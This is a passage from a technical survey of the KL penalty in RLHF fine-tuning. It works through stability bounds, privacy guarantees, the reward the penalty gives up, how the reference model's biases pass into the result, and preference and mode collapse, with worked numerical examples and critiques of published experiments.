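A bound for positive β is easy to prove when the whole response counts as one decision. There are no later rewards in that case, so γ drops out. Let the reward change from r to r + Δ, where no response's reward changes by more than δ in either direction. Introduce the change gradually, as r + tΔ with t going from 0 to 1, and let π_t be the optimum along the way. By the formula for the optimum, π_t(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp((r(y) + tΔ(y))/β). Differentiating gives

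$$\frac{d\pi_t(y)}{dt}=\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\beta}\big(\Delta(y)-\bar\Delta_t\big),$$

where Δ̄_t is the average of Δ under π_t. A response gains probability when its reward rises by more than the average.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so it grows at a rate of at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_y\pi_t(y)\,\big|\Delta(y)-\bar\Delta_t\big|\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{2\beta}.$$

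The inequality holds because numbers between −δ and δ differ from their mean by at most δ on average, a limit reached when half the probability is at each end. Adding up the growth from t = 0 to t = 1 gives a total variation distance of at most δ/(2β).

This is Xu's bound with β in place of α and γ set to zero. The reference affects π_t, but the inequality holds for any π_t, so the bound holds for every reference. Brown and colleagues likewise describe the theory of the KL penalty as a straightforward extension of entropy-bonus theory.

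Expected reward is a linear function of the policy's probabilities, so it is highest at a corner of the set of possible policies, and a small change in the reward can move the maximum to a different corner. The penalty makes the objective curved, so a small change in the reward moves the maximum only slightly. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a general version of this result for strongly convex penalties, whose curvature never falls below some positive level. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) includes the KL penalty with an arbitrary reference among its examples.

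The bound can be tightened when rewards mostly move together, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the policy. If s is the gap between the largest and smallest change in reward, the distance is at most s/(4β). This is never worse than δ/(2β), because s is at most 2δ. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) saves a factor of two in the same way. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the constant of one half in bounds of this kind can't be lowered, even when bounding only the change in one response's probability.

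For a language model, δ is the change in the reward of a whole response. If each of 1,000 tokens has its own reward and each reward can change by 0.01, the total can change by 10. At β = 0.1, the bound on total variation distance is then 50, which is useless because that distance never exceeds 1. Xu's version has the same weakness when γ is close to 1.

### Two tied answers

Suppose two answers have equal rewards, the reference gives each 50 percent, and the reward for one of them rises by 0.01.

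| β | New probability of the raised answer | Shift in probability | General bound, δ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.49995 | 5 |

In the first two rows, the actual shift is half the general bound because only one reward changed. The bound based on the spread, s/(4β), is almost exactly equal to the shift in these rows. At β = 0.001, both bounds exceed 1, the largest possible shift.

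The optimum is still continuous at β = 0.001. Raising the first answer's reward by 0.0001 instead of 0.01 would move its probability only to 0.525. To take that probability from 10 to 90 percent, the difference in reward has to change by about 4.4β, which is 0.44 at β = 0.1 and 0.0044 at β = 0.001. Whether that counts as stable depends on how accurately anyone can measure the reward. If retraining a reward model typically shifts its scores by 0.01, more than twice the 0.0044 needed, the optimum at β = 0.001 is discontinuous for practical purposes.

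A reference policy that strongly favors one answer helps stabilize behavior only at larger values of β. Suppose two answers have equal rewards, and the reference gives the first a probability of 1 percent and the second 99 percent. If the first answer's reward then rises by 0.01, its probability after fine-tuning goes from 1 to 1.1 percent at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, the same increase multiplies the answer's odds by about 22,000 and raises its probability from 1 to 99.6 percent.

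Continuity also weakens the effect of small reward differences that developers add on purpose. Xu describes a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which a response misses a requested length. A correct response that is 100 tokens off therefore scores 0.97 instead of 1. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would never produce that response if a correct one of the right length existed. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the deduction lowers the odds of the off-length response against the right-length one by only about a quarter from their value under the reference model, compared with a factor of about 10 trillion at β = 0.001.

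Learned reward models rarely give equally good answers exactly the same score, and the gaps can be large. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. One popular reward model gave Barbora Strýcová −1.7 and Hsieh Su-wei −8.2, although they won the women's doubles together. Even at β = 1, that gap of 6.5 multiplies the odds of answering Strýcová rather than Hsieh by about 665. If another version of the reward model reversed the two scores, the optimal policy would shift toward Hsieh by the same factor, and the continuity bound is too loose to usefully limit a change that big.

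Their remedy is to group responses whose scores are too close for the reward model to distinguish reliably, and give each group a single score. They estimate reliability by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the scores vary. In tests of math and instruction following, policies trained on the grouped scores did at least about as well as those trained on raw scores, and often much better. The KL-penalized optimum keeps the reference policy's odds between responses in the same group. But a response near the edge of a group can move up a whole level when its raw score barely changes. If levels are 1 apart and β is 0.1, that multiplies its odds relative to responses whose level stayed the same by about 22,000.

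### What one data point can change

Total variation distance can hide large changes in rare behavior. With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the bound of 0.05 would by itself allow the probability of a harmful response to rise from one in a million to nearly 5 percent. A bound on probability ratios rules this out. If no reward changes by more than δ, each weight π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) changes by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), and so does their sum Z. Each response's log-probability therefore changes by at most 2δ/β, so the harmful response can become at most 1.22 times as likely. With the same δ and β = 0.001, the limit is a factor of 485 million.

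*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to prove a privacy guarantee. A procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one data point changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most exp(ε). If one data point can change the reward by at most δ, sampling a response from the penalized optimum is ε-differentially private with ε = 2δ/β. When the reference is uniform, this sampling procedure is the exponential mechanism, a standard privacy tool.

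How much one data point matters depends on the reward model. Zhang and colleagues work out the case where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and the training data are n human comparisons. If only one comparison's label changes,

$$\varepsilon=\frac{(2+2e^{2B})\,k\,d}{n\beta},$$

where B limits the size of the weights and k is larger when the comparisons cover some features poorly. With 100 features, 100,000 comparisons, B = k = 1 and β = 0.1, ε is about 0.17. At β = 0.001 it is about 17.

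A team that retrains its reward model usually changes more than one label. The worst-case limits for each label add up, so changing 1 percent of the labels in this example raises the limit from 0.17 to about 170, which is too large to guarantee anything. The real effect may be far smaller, since many changes would partly cancel. Neural reward models also have no known limit of this kind, because their scores aren't weighted sums of fixed features.

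The result is weaker still as a privacy guarantee. It covers one sampled response, and the limits add up over repeated samples. (This doesn't affect stability, since sampling leaves the policy unchanged.) The guarantee also assumes near-exact training. If the trained policy's log-probabilities can differ from the optimum's by up to c, ε grows by 2c.

In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) instead protect labelers by randomly flipping some labels before the trainer sees them, so the protection doesn't depend on β. At ε = 1, each label has a 73 percent chance of staying unchanged, and 100,000 labels are about as useful as 21,000 labels without random flipping. The KL penalty doesn't make the labels less useful in this way, but it lets the trainer see the raw labels.

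### Hedging against an adversary

The penalty also has an interpretation in which the reward is uncertain. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe regularized training as a game. The policy chooses its probabilities, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount a(y) from each response's reward. A negative a(y) raises the reward. For the KL penalty, the adversary must obey

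$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{a(y)/\beta}\le 1.$$

The most that the adversary can take from a policy is exactly its KL penalty. To see this, write the expected loss minus the penalty as

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,a(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{a(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}.$$

An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the right side is at most β times the logarithm of the sum in the constraint, and that logarithm is at most zero. The adversary reaches this limit by choosing a(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which lowers the reward for responses that training made more common and raises it for those it made rarer. For a fixed policy, the penalized objective is therefore the minimum average reward across all the rewards the adversary could produce.

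Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a 50 percent probability. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer a 73 percent probability. The adversary's best reply is to cut that answer's reward by 0.38 and raise the other's by 0.62, which leaves both at 0.62. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better answer a 99.995 percent probability, and the adversary can cut its reward by only 0.07, which leaves both answers at 0.93. The weaker penalty therefore gives a higher guaranteed reward, but the guarantee covers a smaller range of errors in the reward. In both cases the adversary makes the two rewards equal, so the policy can't gain by shifting probability between the answers.

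The adversary can subtract at most β log(1/π_ref(y)) from a response's reward. At β = 0.1, the limit is 0.07 for a response that the reference policy produces half the time and 0.46 for one it produces 1 percent of the time. The policy is therefore robust to larger overestimates of reward for rare responses, which is sensible if the reward model was trained on few of them.

However, the constraint prevents the adversary from lowering one reward without raising another, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reward model that overrates a single response and is right about all the others. The guarantee limits how much reward a fixed policy loses if the reward changes, whereas the continuity bound limits how far the policy moves if someone retrains it on the changed reward.

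### From the exact optimum to trained models

All these results concern the exact optimum. If two training runs each end within a total variation distance of 0.2 of their own optimum, their policies can differ by up to 0.4 more than the bound allows. Xu acknowledges that the analysis leaves out training noise from small batches and random sampling, which can push a policy back and forth between nearly tied responses. The penalty's strength in practice may also differ from the β in the trainer's settings.

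The bounds also depend on the largest change in reward for any response, including gibberish that no tester would think to score. That change can't exceed 1 if the reward is limited to the range from 0 to 1, but it can be much larger for an unbounded learned reward model. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of one in a million, all rewards start equal, and a new reward model scores only that response 2 points higher. Its probability rises to 99.8 percent at β = 0.1 but stays below one in 100,000 at β = 1.

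Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model on three kinds of prompts (safety, human values and general tasks), each with its own reward model. Two runs used the same data in the same proportions and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. The resulting models performed quite differently on several safety and human-values benchmarks that weren't part of training. A third run kept the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal, and its results also changed considerably.

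The evidence here that small changes in reward can cause large changes in policy is weaker than Xu claims. Xu doesn't give the size of the modification, and with only one model per condition, ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the difference. The third run removed prompts but didn't change the reward. Removing prompts doesn't affect the exact optimum for the remaining ones, so the result must come from how the network generalizes or from the training process, and the theorems cover neither. The runs also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. At that strength, almost any shift in policy is compatible with the theory, so the results hardly test it.

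Xu also applies the theory to published results by Fu and colleagues on models trained to reason. For one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on math problems rose from 14 to 28 percent, while the share of responses that met every instruction about format, length or language fell from 16 to 10 percent. Xu attributes the drop to a reward that ignored these instructions. But if two correct responses earn the same reward, the KL-penalized optimum keeps their relative odds from the reference model, so ignoring the instructions can't by itself make the response that follows them less likely relative to the other. Correct responses may have followed the instructions less often than incorrect ones before training, or training may have drifted away from the optimum.

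Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic quantitative tests of its predictions. Such a test would need to measure the change in reward, repeat each run with several seeds, and vary β. If the bound describes real training, the shift in behavior caused by a small change in reward should be roughly inversely proportional to β, after accounting for variation between seeds.

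## How much reward the penalty gives up

Gaining continuity means losing some reward. To isolate this loss, we can assume the reward is exactly right, so that a higher score always means a better response. The penalty's only drawback at the optimum is then the regularization bias, the expected reward that π* loses.

### A bound proportional to β

For a given prompt, let r_max be the highest reward and π_max any policy that always achieves it. Since π* maximizes the penalized objective, π_max can't score higher on it:

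$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;r_{\max}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\max}\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Rearranging gives

$$r_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\;\le\;\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\max}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\max}\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last step drops a divergence that can't be negative. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the same short proof for sequences of decisions and point out that it also works for other penalties.

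The bound is β ln(1/p), where p is the probability under π_ref of the best response, or the combined probability of the best responses if several tie. The bound grows only logarithmically as p shrinks. It is 4.6β when p is 1 percent and 13.8β when p is one in a million.

In the earlier three-answer example, the best answer, C, had a reward of 2 and a reference probability of 1 percent. The table compares the actual loss with both versions of the bound.

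| β | Simple bound, β ln 100 | Bound that keeps the optimum's own KL | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.084 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.00072 | 0.00066 |

At β = 1 both bounds are useless, since even a policy that always gave the worst answer would lose only 1. Choosing a different comparison policy gives a better bound. By the same argument, the loss is at most the comparison policy's own shortfall in reward plus β times its divergence from the reference. The reference has zero divergence from itself and a shortfall of 0.845, so the loss can't exceed 0.845 at any β. At β = 1 the optimum loses only slightly less than that, while at β = 0.1 it recovers 90 percent of the reference's shortfall.

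### Why the loss can fall much faster than β

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the simple bound but shrinks the actual loss by a factor of almost 130. This is because, by the log-odds formula, a response whose reward is g below the best has odds against the best response equal to the reference's odds multiplied by exp(−g/β), and halving β squares that factor.

Let Δ be the gap between the best reward and the next-best. When β is no larger than Δ, adding up the losses from all the inferior responses gives

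$$r_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\;\le\;\frac{1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{best})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{best})}\;\Delta\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

The loss therefore shrinks exponentially in 1/β, at a rate set by Δ. In the three-answer example, Δ is 0.5, and the bound on the loss is 0.33 at β = 0.1 and 0.002 at β = 0.05.

Müller and Cayci prove a similar result for sequences of decisions, where early choices affect what is possible later. Their proof treats 1/β as time, over which each response's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's average reward. The linear bound guarantees that this average approaches the maximum, so a response that is Δ below the best eventually loses log-probability at a rate close to Δ. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the exponential rate can't be improved in general. For sequences, however, Δ is the smallest gap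 at any decision point. If every token counts as a decision, one nearly irrelevant word choice could make Δ tiny.

The exponential decline also starts late if the best option is rare. Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, illustrates this with one good option among d options, all equally likely under the reference. Until 1/β is about ln d divided by the gap, the optimum puts almost no probability on the good option. With a million options and a gap of 1, the good option's probability is below 1 percent at β = 0.11 but reaches 99.8 percent at β = 0.05.

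### Near-ties are slow to resolve but cheap

A response that scores almost as well as the best makes Δ small, so a very small β is needed to get rid of it. But the policy loses little by keeping it. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference, with a reward gap of g. The loss is then

$$\frac{g}{1+e^{g/\beta}}.$$

At β = 0.1, the penalty reduces expected reward by 0.0005 when two responses differ in reward by 0.001, and by 0.00005 when they differ by 1. The loss is largest, at 0.028, when the gap is about 0.13. It is small for small gaps because the responses are almost equally good, and for large gaps because the optimal policy rarely produces the worse response.

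Weed handles near-ties by treating every option within some tolerance of the best as good enough. The bound is then the tolerance plus an exponential term whose rate depends on the gap between those options and the rest. This helps if a few responses are nearly tied and the others are clearly worse.

Scores from a learned reward model may have no clear gaps between them. If the rewards of the reference's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss is almost exactly β for any β up to about 0.2, so halving β only halves the loss. Weed credits Rigollet with the related observation that the linear rate is the best possible in an infinite-dimensional version of the problem. The exponential rate is therefore most useful for verifiable rewards, where a correct response scores a full point more than an incorrect one.

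### Correct or incorrect answers

When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, only the reference's success rate and β matter. Let R₀ be the probability that the reference answers correctly. The correct responses have a combined weight of R₀ exp(1/β) before rescaling, and the incorrect ones have 1 − R₀. The optimum's success rate is therefore

$$\frac{R_0}{R_0+(1-R_0)\,e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

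Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, as the end point of training in a simplified model of reasoning. Under this formula, the log-odds of success at the penalized optimum are exactly 1/β higher than before training, whatever their starting value.

| Reference success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β at which success reaches one half |
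|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | already there |
| 1 percent | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.99% | 0.22 |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% | 0.072 |

The last column is 1/ln((1 − R₀)/R₀). Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the reference keeps the reference's distribution over correct responses and removes everything else. Its KL divergence is ln(1/R₀), so its penalty, which is also the linear bound here, is β ln(1/R₀). At the β in the last column, this is about 1, which is the most reward that moving all the probability to correct responses could gain. The actual loss near this threshold is 0.5, so the bound is much closer to the actual loss than it was in the three-answer example at small β.

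The transition is more abrupt when success is initially rarer. If the initial success rate is 1 percent, the optimum's success rate climbs from 10 to 90 percent as β falls from 0.42 to 0.15. If the initial rate is one in a million, the same climb happens as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062. In that case, a developer who tried only β = 0.1 and β = 0.05 would see success jump from 2 percent to nearly 100 percent.

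The penalty gives up reward mainly where the reference rarely gives good responses. Suppose the reference succeeds 50 percent of the time on half the prompts and one time in a million on the other half. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's average success rate is 51 percent, and almost all its failures are on the second half.

Some training methods change these figures by rescaling the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the current policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)), which is at most one half. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that the success formula then applies with β√(p(1 − p)) in place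 of β. This makes the penalty at most half as strong, and about a tenth as strong when p is 1 percent.

Since p changes during training, the effective penalty does too. With β = 1 and a reference success rate of 1 percent, optimizing the unscaled reward raises the success rate to 2.7 percent. Under Mroueh's formula, fully optimizing the policy before re-estimating the standard deviation raises the success rate to 99.6 percent in one round. If training instead re-estimates the standard deviation after every small step, the success rate stalls at about 15 percent, because the rescaling weakens the penalty less as success becomes more common.

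### Long responses

Solution length affects the success formula only through R₀, the reference model's total probability of producing a correct solution in any wording. That total can be much larger than the probability of one particular solution, which may be e⁻⁵⁰⁰ for 1,000 tokens. If a solution needs 100 steps and the reference model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, R₀ is about 0.00003 and the threshold β is 0.095. If it needs 200 steps, the threshold is 0.047. When errors accumulate in this way, the β needed for a given success rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps.

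By contrast, a task that depends on one early choice may require only a small KL divergence, however long the response is. Cheng and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on math. On one programming problem, the original model's 16 responses used three different strategies, while the trained model's 16 responses all used one of those three. If the original model chose that strategy a third of the time, always choosing it would produce a KL divergence of ln 3, about 1.1 nats. The divergence would be no larger for a longer program, as long as training didn't change how likely the rest of the text was once the strategy was chosen.

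The penalty is much larger for changes that affect the whole text. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a study of training without answer labels, proves that the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to length if the policy departs from the reference at a constant fraction of positions. Suppose a reward requires a particular style throughout, and that style adds an average of 0.01 nats of KL divergence per token. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for a 100-token response and 1 for a 1,000-token response, which equals the full reward for a correct answer if rewards are 0 or 1. A penalty strength that works for short answers can therefore prevent the same change in long ones.

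### Reward lost to slow training

All these losses are present at the exact optimum, so more training can't remove them. A real run may also lose reward because it stops before the optimum. If a trained policy's penalized score is ε below that of π*, the linear bound on its loss in reward becomes β KL(π_max‖π_ref) + ε. Lowering β shrinks the first term but doesn't necessarily shrink ε.

Cheng and colleagues' simplified model separates the two effects. In their model, a policy first picks a strategy and then writes an answer. Let p be the probability of picking a strategy that works, and R₀ its value under the reference. If a working strategy almost always leads to a correct answer, p grows at a rate proportional to

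$$\big[p(1-p)\big]^2\Big\{1-\beta\Big[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{R_0}{1-R_0}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Training stops where the expression in braces reaches zero, which is the optimum given by the success formula. The squared factor doesn't change that end point, but it makes progress extremely slow when p is small. With a negligible penalty, training takes about 9,200 times as long to reach a success rate of one half when it starts from one in a million as when it starts from 1 percent. The threshold β differs between these cases by only a factor of three.

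Most of that time passes while p is still tiny and the expression in braces is close to 1, so the penalty causes little of the delay. It slows progress more later on. With R₀ at 1 percent and β = 0.1, the penalty roughly halves the speed of progress at p = 0.5, although the final success rate is 99.6 percent.

The model assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. If the success rate is 1 percent, 85 percent of groups of 16 responses contain no correct response. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so it provides no information about how to improve the policy.

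*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit on speed. With the KL penalty included in the objective, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. For a 0-or-1 reward, the variance is R₀(1 − R₀), so it is small when success is rare. The result builds on *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), which showed that the gradient of the expected reward becomes small when the rewards of likely responses barely differ.

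Razin and colleagues also showed that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be slow. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. They then compressed those scores, which kept the ranking of responses but cut the reward variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Training on the compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on several less accurate reward models. Across all the rewards they tried, the correlation between initial reward variance and the gain in training reward after one pass through the data was 0.98. Compressing the scores also has the same effect on the optimum as raising β. In a run with a KL penalty, small differences in reward can therefore both slow training and increase the amount of reward given up at the optimum.

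A reference policy that is too confident can make training less stable and reduce the reward it achieves. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied reference policies that draw continuous actions from a normal distribution. Shifting the mean of such a distribution by a distance d produces a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²) nats, where σ is the standard deviation, so halving σ quadruples the divergence. As σ approached zero, the divergence became large enough to cause numerical errors, and learning was slow, unstable and suboptimal.

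Mroueh's experiment suggests that slow training can matter far more than regularization bias. Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems, using GRPO with β = 0.1 and one pass through the training set. The average success rate on test problems rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. GRPO's rescaling lowers the effective β to 0.05 or less, and at 0.05 the optimal policy succeeds 99.8 percent of the time even when the reference model succeeds once in a million tries. If β worked as the formula assumes, the penalty explains very little of the gap between 37.5 and 100 percent. Unfinished training probably explains much of it, along with imperfect transfer from training to test problems.

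Mroueh also reports that success rates barely moved on problems the reference model had never solved, and takes this as support for the theory, which predicts no improvement when the reference model's success rate is exactly zero. But the estimates used only 50 samples per problem, and a model with a true success rate of 1 percent would fail all 50 about 61 percent of the time. The optimal policy would still solve such a problem close to 100 percent of the time, so the lack of progress would be a failure of training or transfer, and lowering β would hardly help.

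## How the reference model's biases pass into the result

Regularization bias measures the reward lost to the penalty. The penalty also affects how the policy divides its probability among responses that score equally or almost equally, a division that barely changes expected reward. At the optimum, this division depends heavily on the reference model, whether or not the developer intended this.

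### Equal rewards keep the reference's odds

If two responses have the same reward, the reward term in the log-odds formula is zero, so the odds between them stay the same as under the reference at every β. Suppose a problem has two correct proofs, and the reference produces the first 30 percent of the time, the second 2 percent, and a wrong answer otherwise. With a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else, the optimum gives the two proofs probabilities of 53 and 3.5 percent at β = 1, and 94 and 6 percent at β = 0.1. Lowering β shifts probability from wrong answers to both proofs, but the first remains 15 times as likely as the second.

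The same applies to any bias that doesn't affect the reward. If the reference model writes the nurse in a story as a woman nine times out of ten, and the nurse's gender doesn't change the story's score, the optimal policy does so in the same proportion at every β.

Switching to forward KL doesn't help. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, derives the optimum under a forward-KL penalty as

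$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they again keep the reference's odds.

### Preference collapse

The reference model's influence is easiest to object to on questions where people disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model's answers to such questions should reproduce the split, so if 70 percent of people prefer A to B, the model should answer A 70 percent of the time. They call it preference collapse when the policy virtually ignores the minority.

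A reward model that perfectly fits a 70–30 split in favor of A scores A higher by 0.85. The optimum then multiplies the reference model's odds of A by (7/3)^(1/β).

| Reference's share for A | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | β that gives 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 21% | 99.8% | 0.28 |
| 50 percent | 70% | 99.98% | 1 |
| 70 percent | 84% | 99.99% | none |
| 90 percent | 95% | over 99.99% | none |

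The optimum reproduces every split only if the reference is even and β is 1. When the reference gives A 10 percent, a β of 0.28 happens to reproduce people's split, but the right value varies between prompts, and a training run normally uses a single β. When the reference already favors A at least as much as people do, no β works, because a reward that favors A can only raise A's share. Even if the reference matches people exactly, A's share rises to 84 percent at β = 1, because the same preference enters once through the reference and again through the reward.

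Xiao and colleagues looked for signs of this in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled pairs of responses and calculated each response's share of the probability the reference model gave to the pair. The shares were often close to 0 or 100 percent, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more spread out. They suspect length is responsible, because each additional token lowers a response's probability, so the longer response in a pair is usually far less likely.

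If that is the reason, the finding is weaker evidence that minority opinions disappear. A view can be worded in an enormous number of ways, so the probability of one 200-token wording is a poor measure of how often the model expresses the view.

### A regularizer that reproduces the split

Xiao and colleagues also worked out which regularizer would make the optimum match the reward model's preferences, with each response's probability proportional to exp(r). They add a term R(π(y)) to each response's reward and look for a function R that gives this optimum for every possible set of rewards. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero requires

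$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big]=-\log\pi+\text{constant},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and C₂/π, averaged over the policy's responses, equals C₂ times the number of possible responses, which is also the same for every policy. That leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy. The preference-matching regularizer is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

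The new regularizer worked badly on real text. After training with it, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step) of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after training with the KL penalty. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48, but some of its output was still unnatural, including a long run of the word "thank".

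They then tried a compromise, which applies the entropy bonus where the reference's probability is at least a threshold α and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They proved that this matches preferences for whole responses whose probability is above the threshold. But the experiments used thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5, and a response of a hundred tokens would not normally have a probability that high, so the code presumably applies the thresholds to single tokens.

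The paper measures success by the KL divergence between how the trained model and the reward model split probability between paired responses. This divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, which are the paper's headline improvements of 29 and 41 percent. With the values of β swapped, the best improvements were 13 percent for Llama and 24 percent for OPT.

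A divergence of 1.57 is still large, since a model that gave 99 percent probability to the answer that only 30 percent of people prefer would score 1.14. The compromise also had side effects on Llama at β = 1. The average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is unexpected because an entropy bonus is meant to raise entropy.

### Red buses and blue buses again

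Debreu's objection about near-duplicate options applies to the pure entropy bonus because the bonus treats every string of tokens as a separate option. With OPT's vocabulary there are about 10¹²⁰³ strings of 256 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. To make gibberish rare at the optimum, the reward model would have to score it more than 2,000 points below good text.

The problem remains even if all the strings are sensible. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer coffee to tea, but there are nine equally good ways to recommend tea and only one to recommend coffee. The preference-matching optimum recommends coffee 21 percent of the time, as if a reference had favored tea nine to one. The entropy bonus therefore replaces the reference's bias with one that favors answers with more wordings.

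An answer's wordings share the probability that the reference gives it, so the KL penalty avoids this problem, but only as long as they all score the same. Suppose an answer has two equally likely wordings, one scoring 0.05 above the answer's average and the other 0.05 below. The answer's total weight before rescaling is then 13 percent higher at β = 0.1 than if both wordings had the average score, and 74 times as high at β = 0.01, because the exponential raises the weight of the higher-scoring wording more than it lowers the weight of the other. With a small β, an answer with many wordings can regain an advantage because the reward model has more chances to overrate one of them.

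### Mode collapse at the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that loss of variety usually results from the objective itself, although researchers often blame faulty training. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to produce the better one. Perfect training would therefore produce a policy with almost no variety.

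They also tested the kind of crossover in the three-answer example, where a rare response with a higher reward overtakes a common one as β falls. In a simulation with 100 possible tokens, the two best groups of tokens had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model favored the lower-reward group. The log-odds formula predicts that the preference flips at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1. Both groups are likely only when β is near the crossing point.

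The argument covers both directions of KL, but they differ in how much probability they leave on the lower-scoring response. The table gives this probability for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0.9.

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | practically 0% | 0.5% |

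Under forward KL, the lower-scoring response's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β, rather than exponentially as it does under reverse KL. Both count as collapse under GX-Chen and colleagues' informal definition, by which a policy avoids collapse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. But in 1,000 samples, the lower-scoring response would appear about five times with a forward-KL penalty and never with a reverse-KL penalty.

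This gives some support to papers that blame the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL's mode-seeking and proposes approximating forward KL minimization instead, while *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL. But if every correct answer scores exactly 1, the direction of the penalty doesn't change the optimum's odds between those answers.

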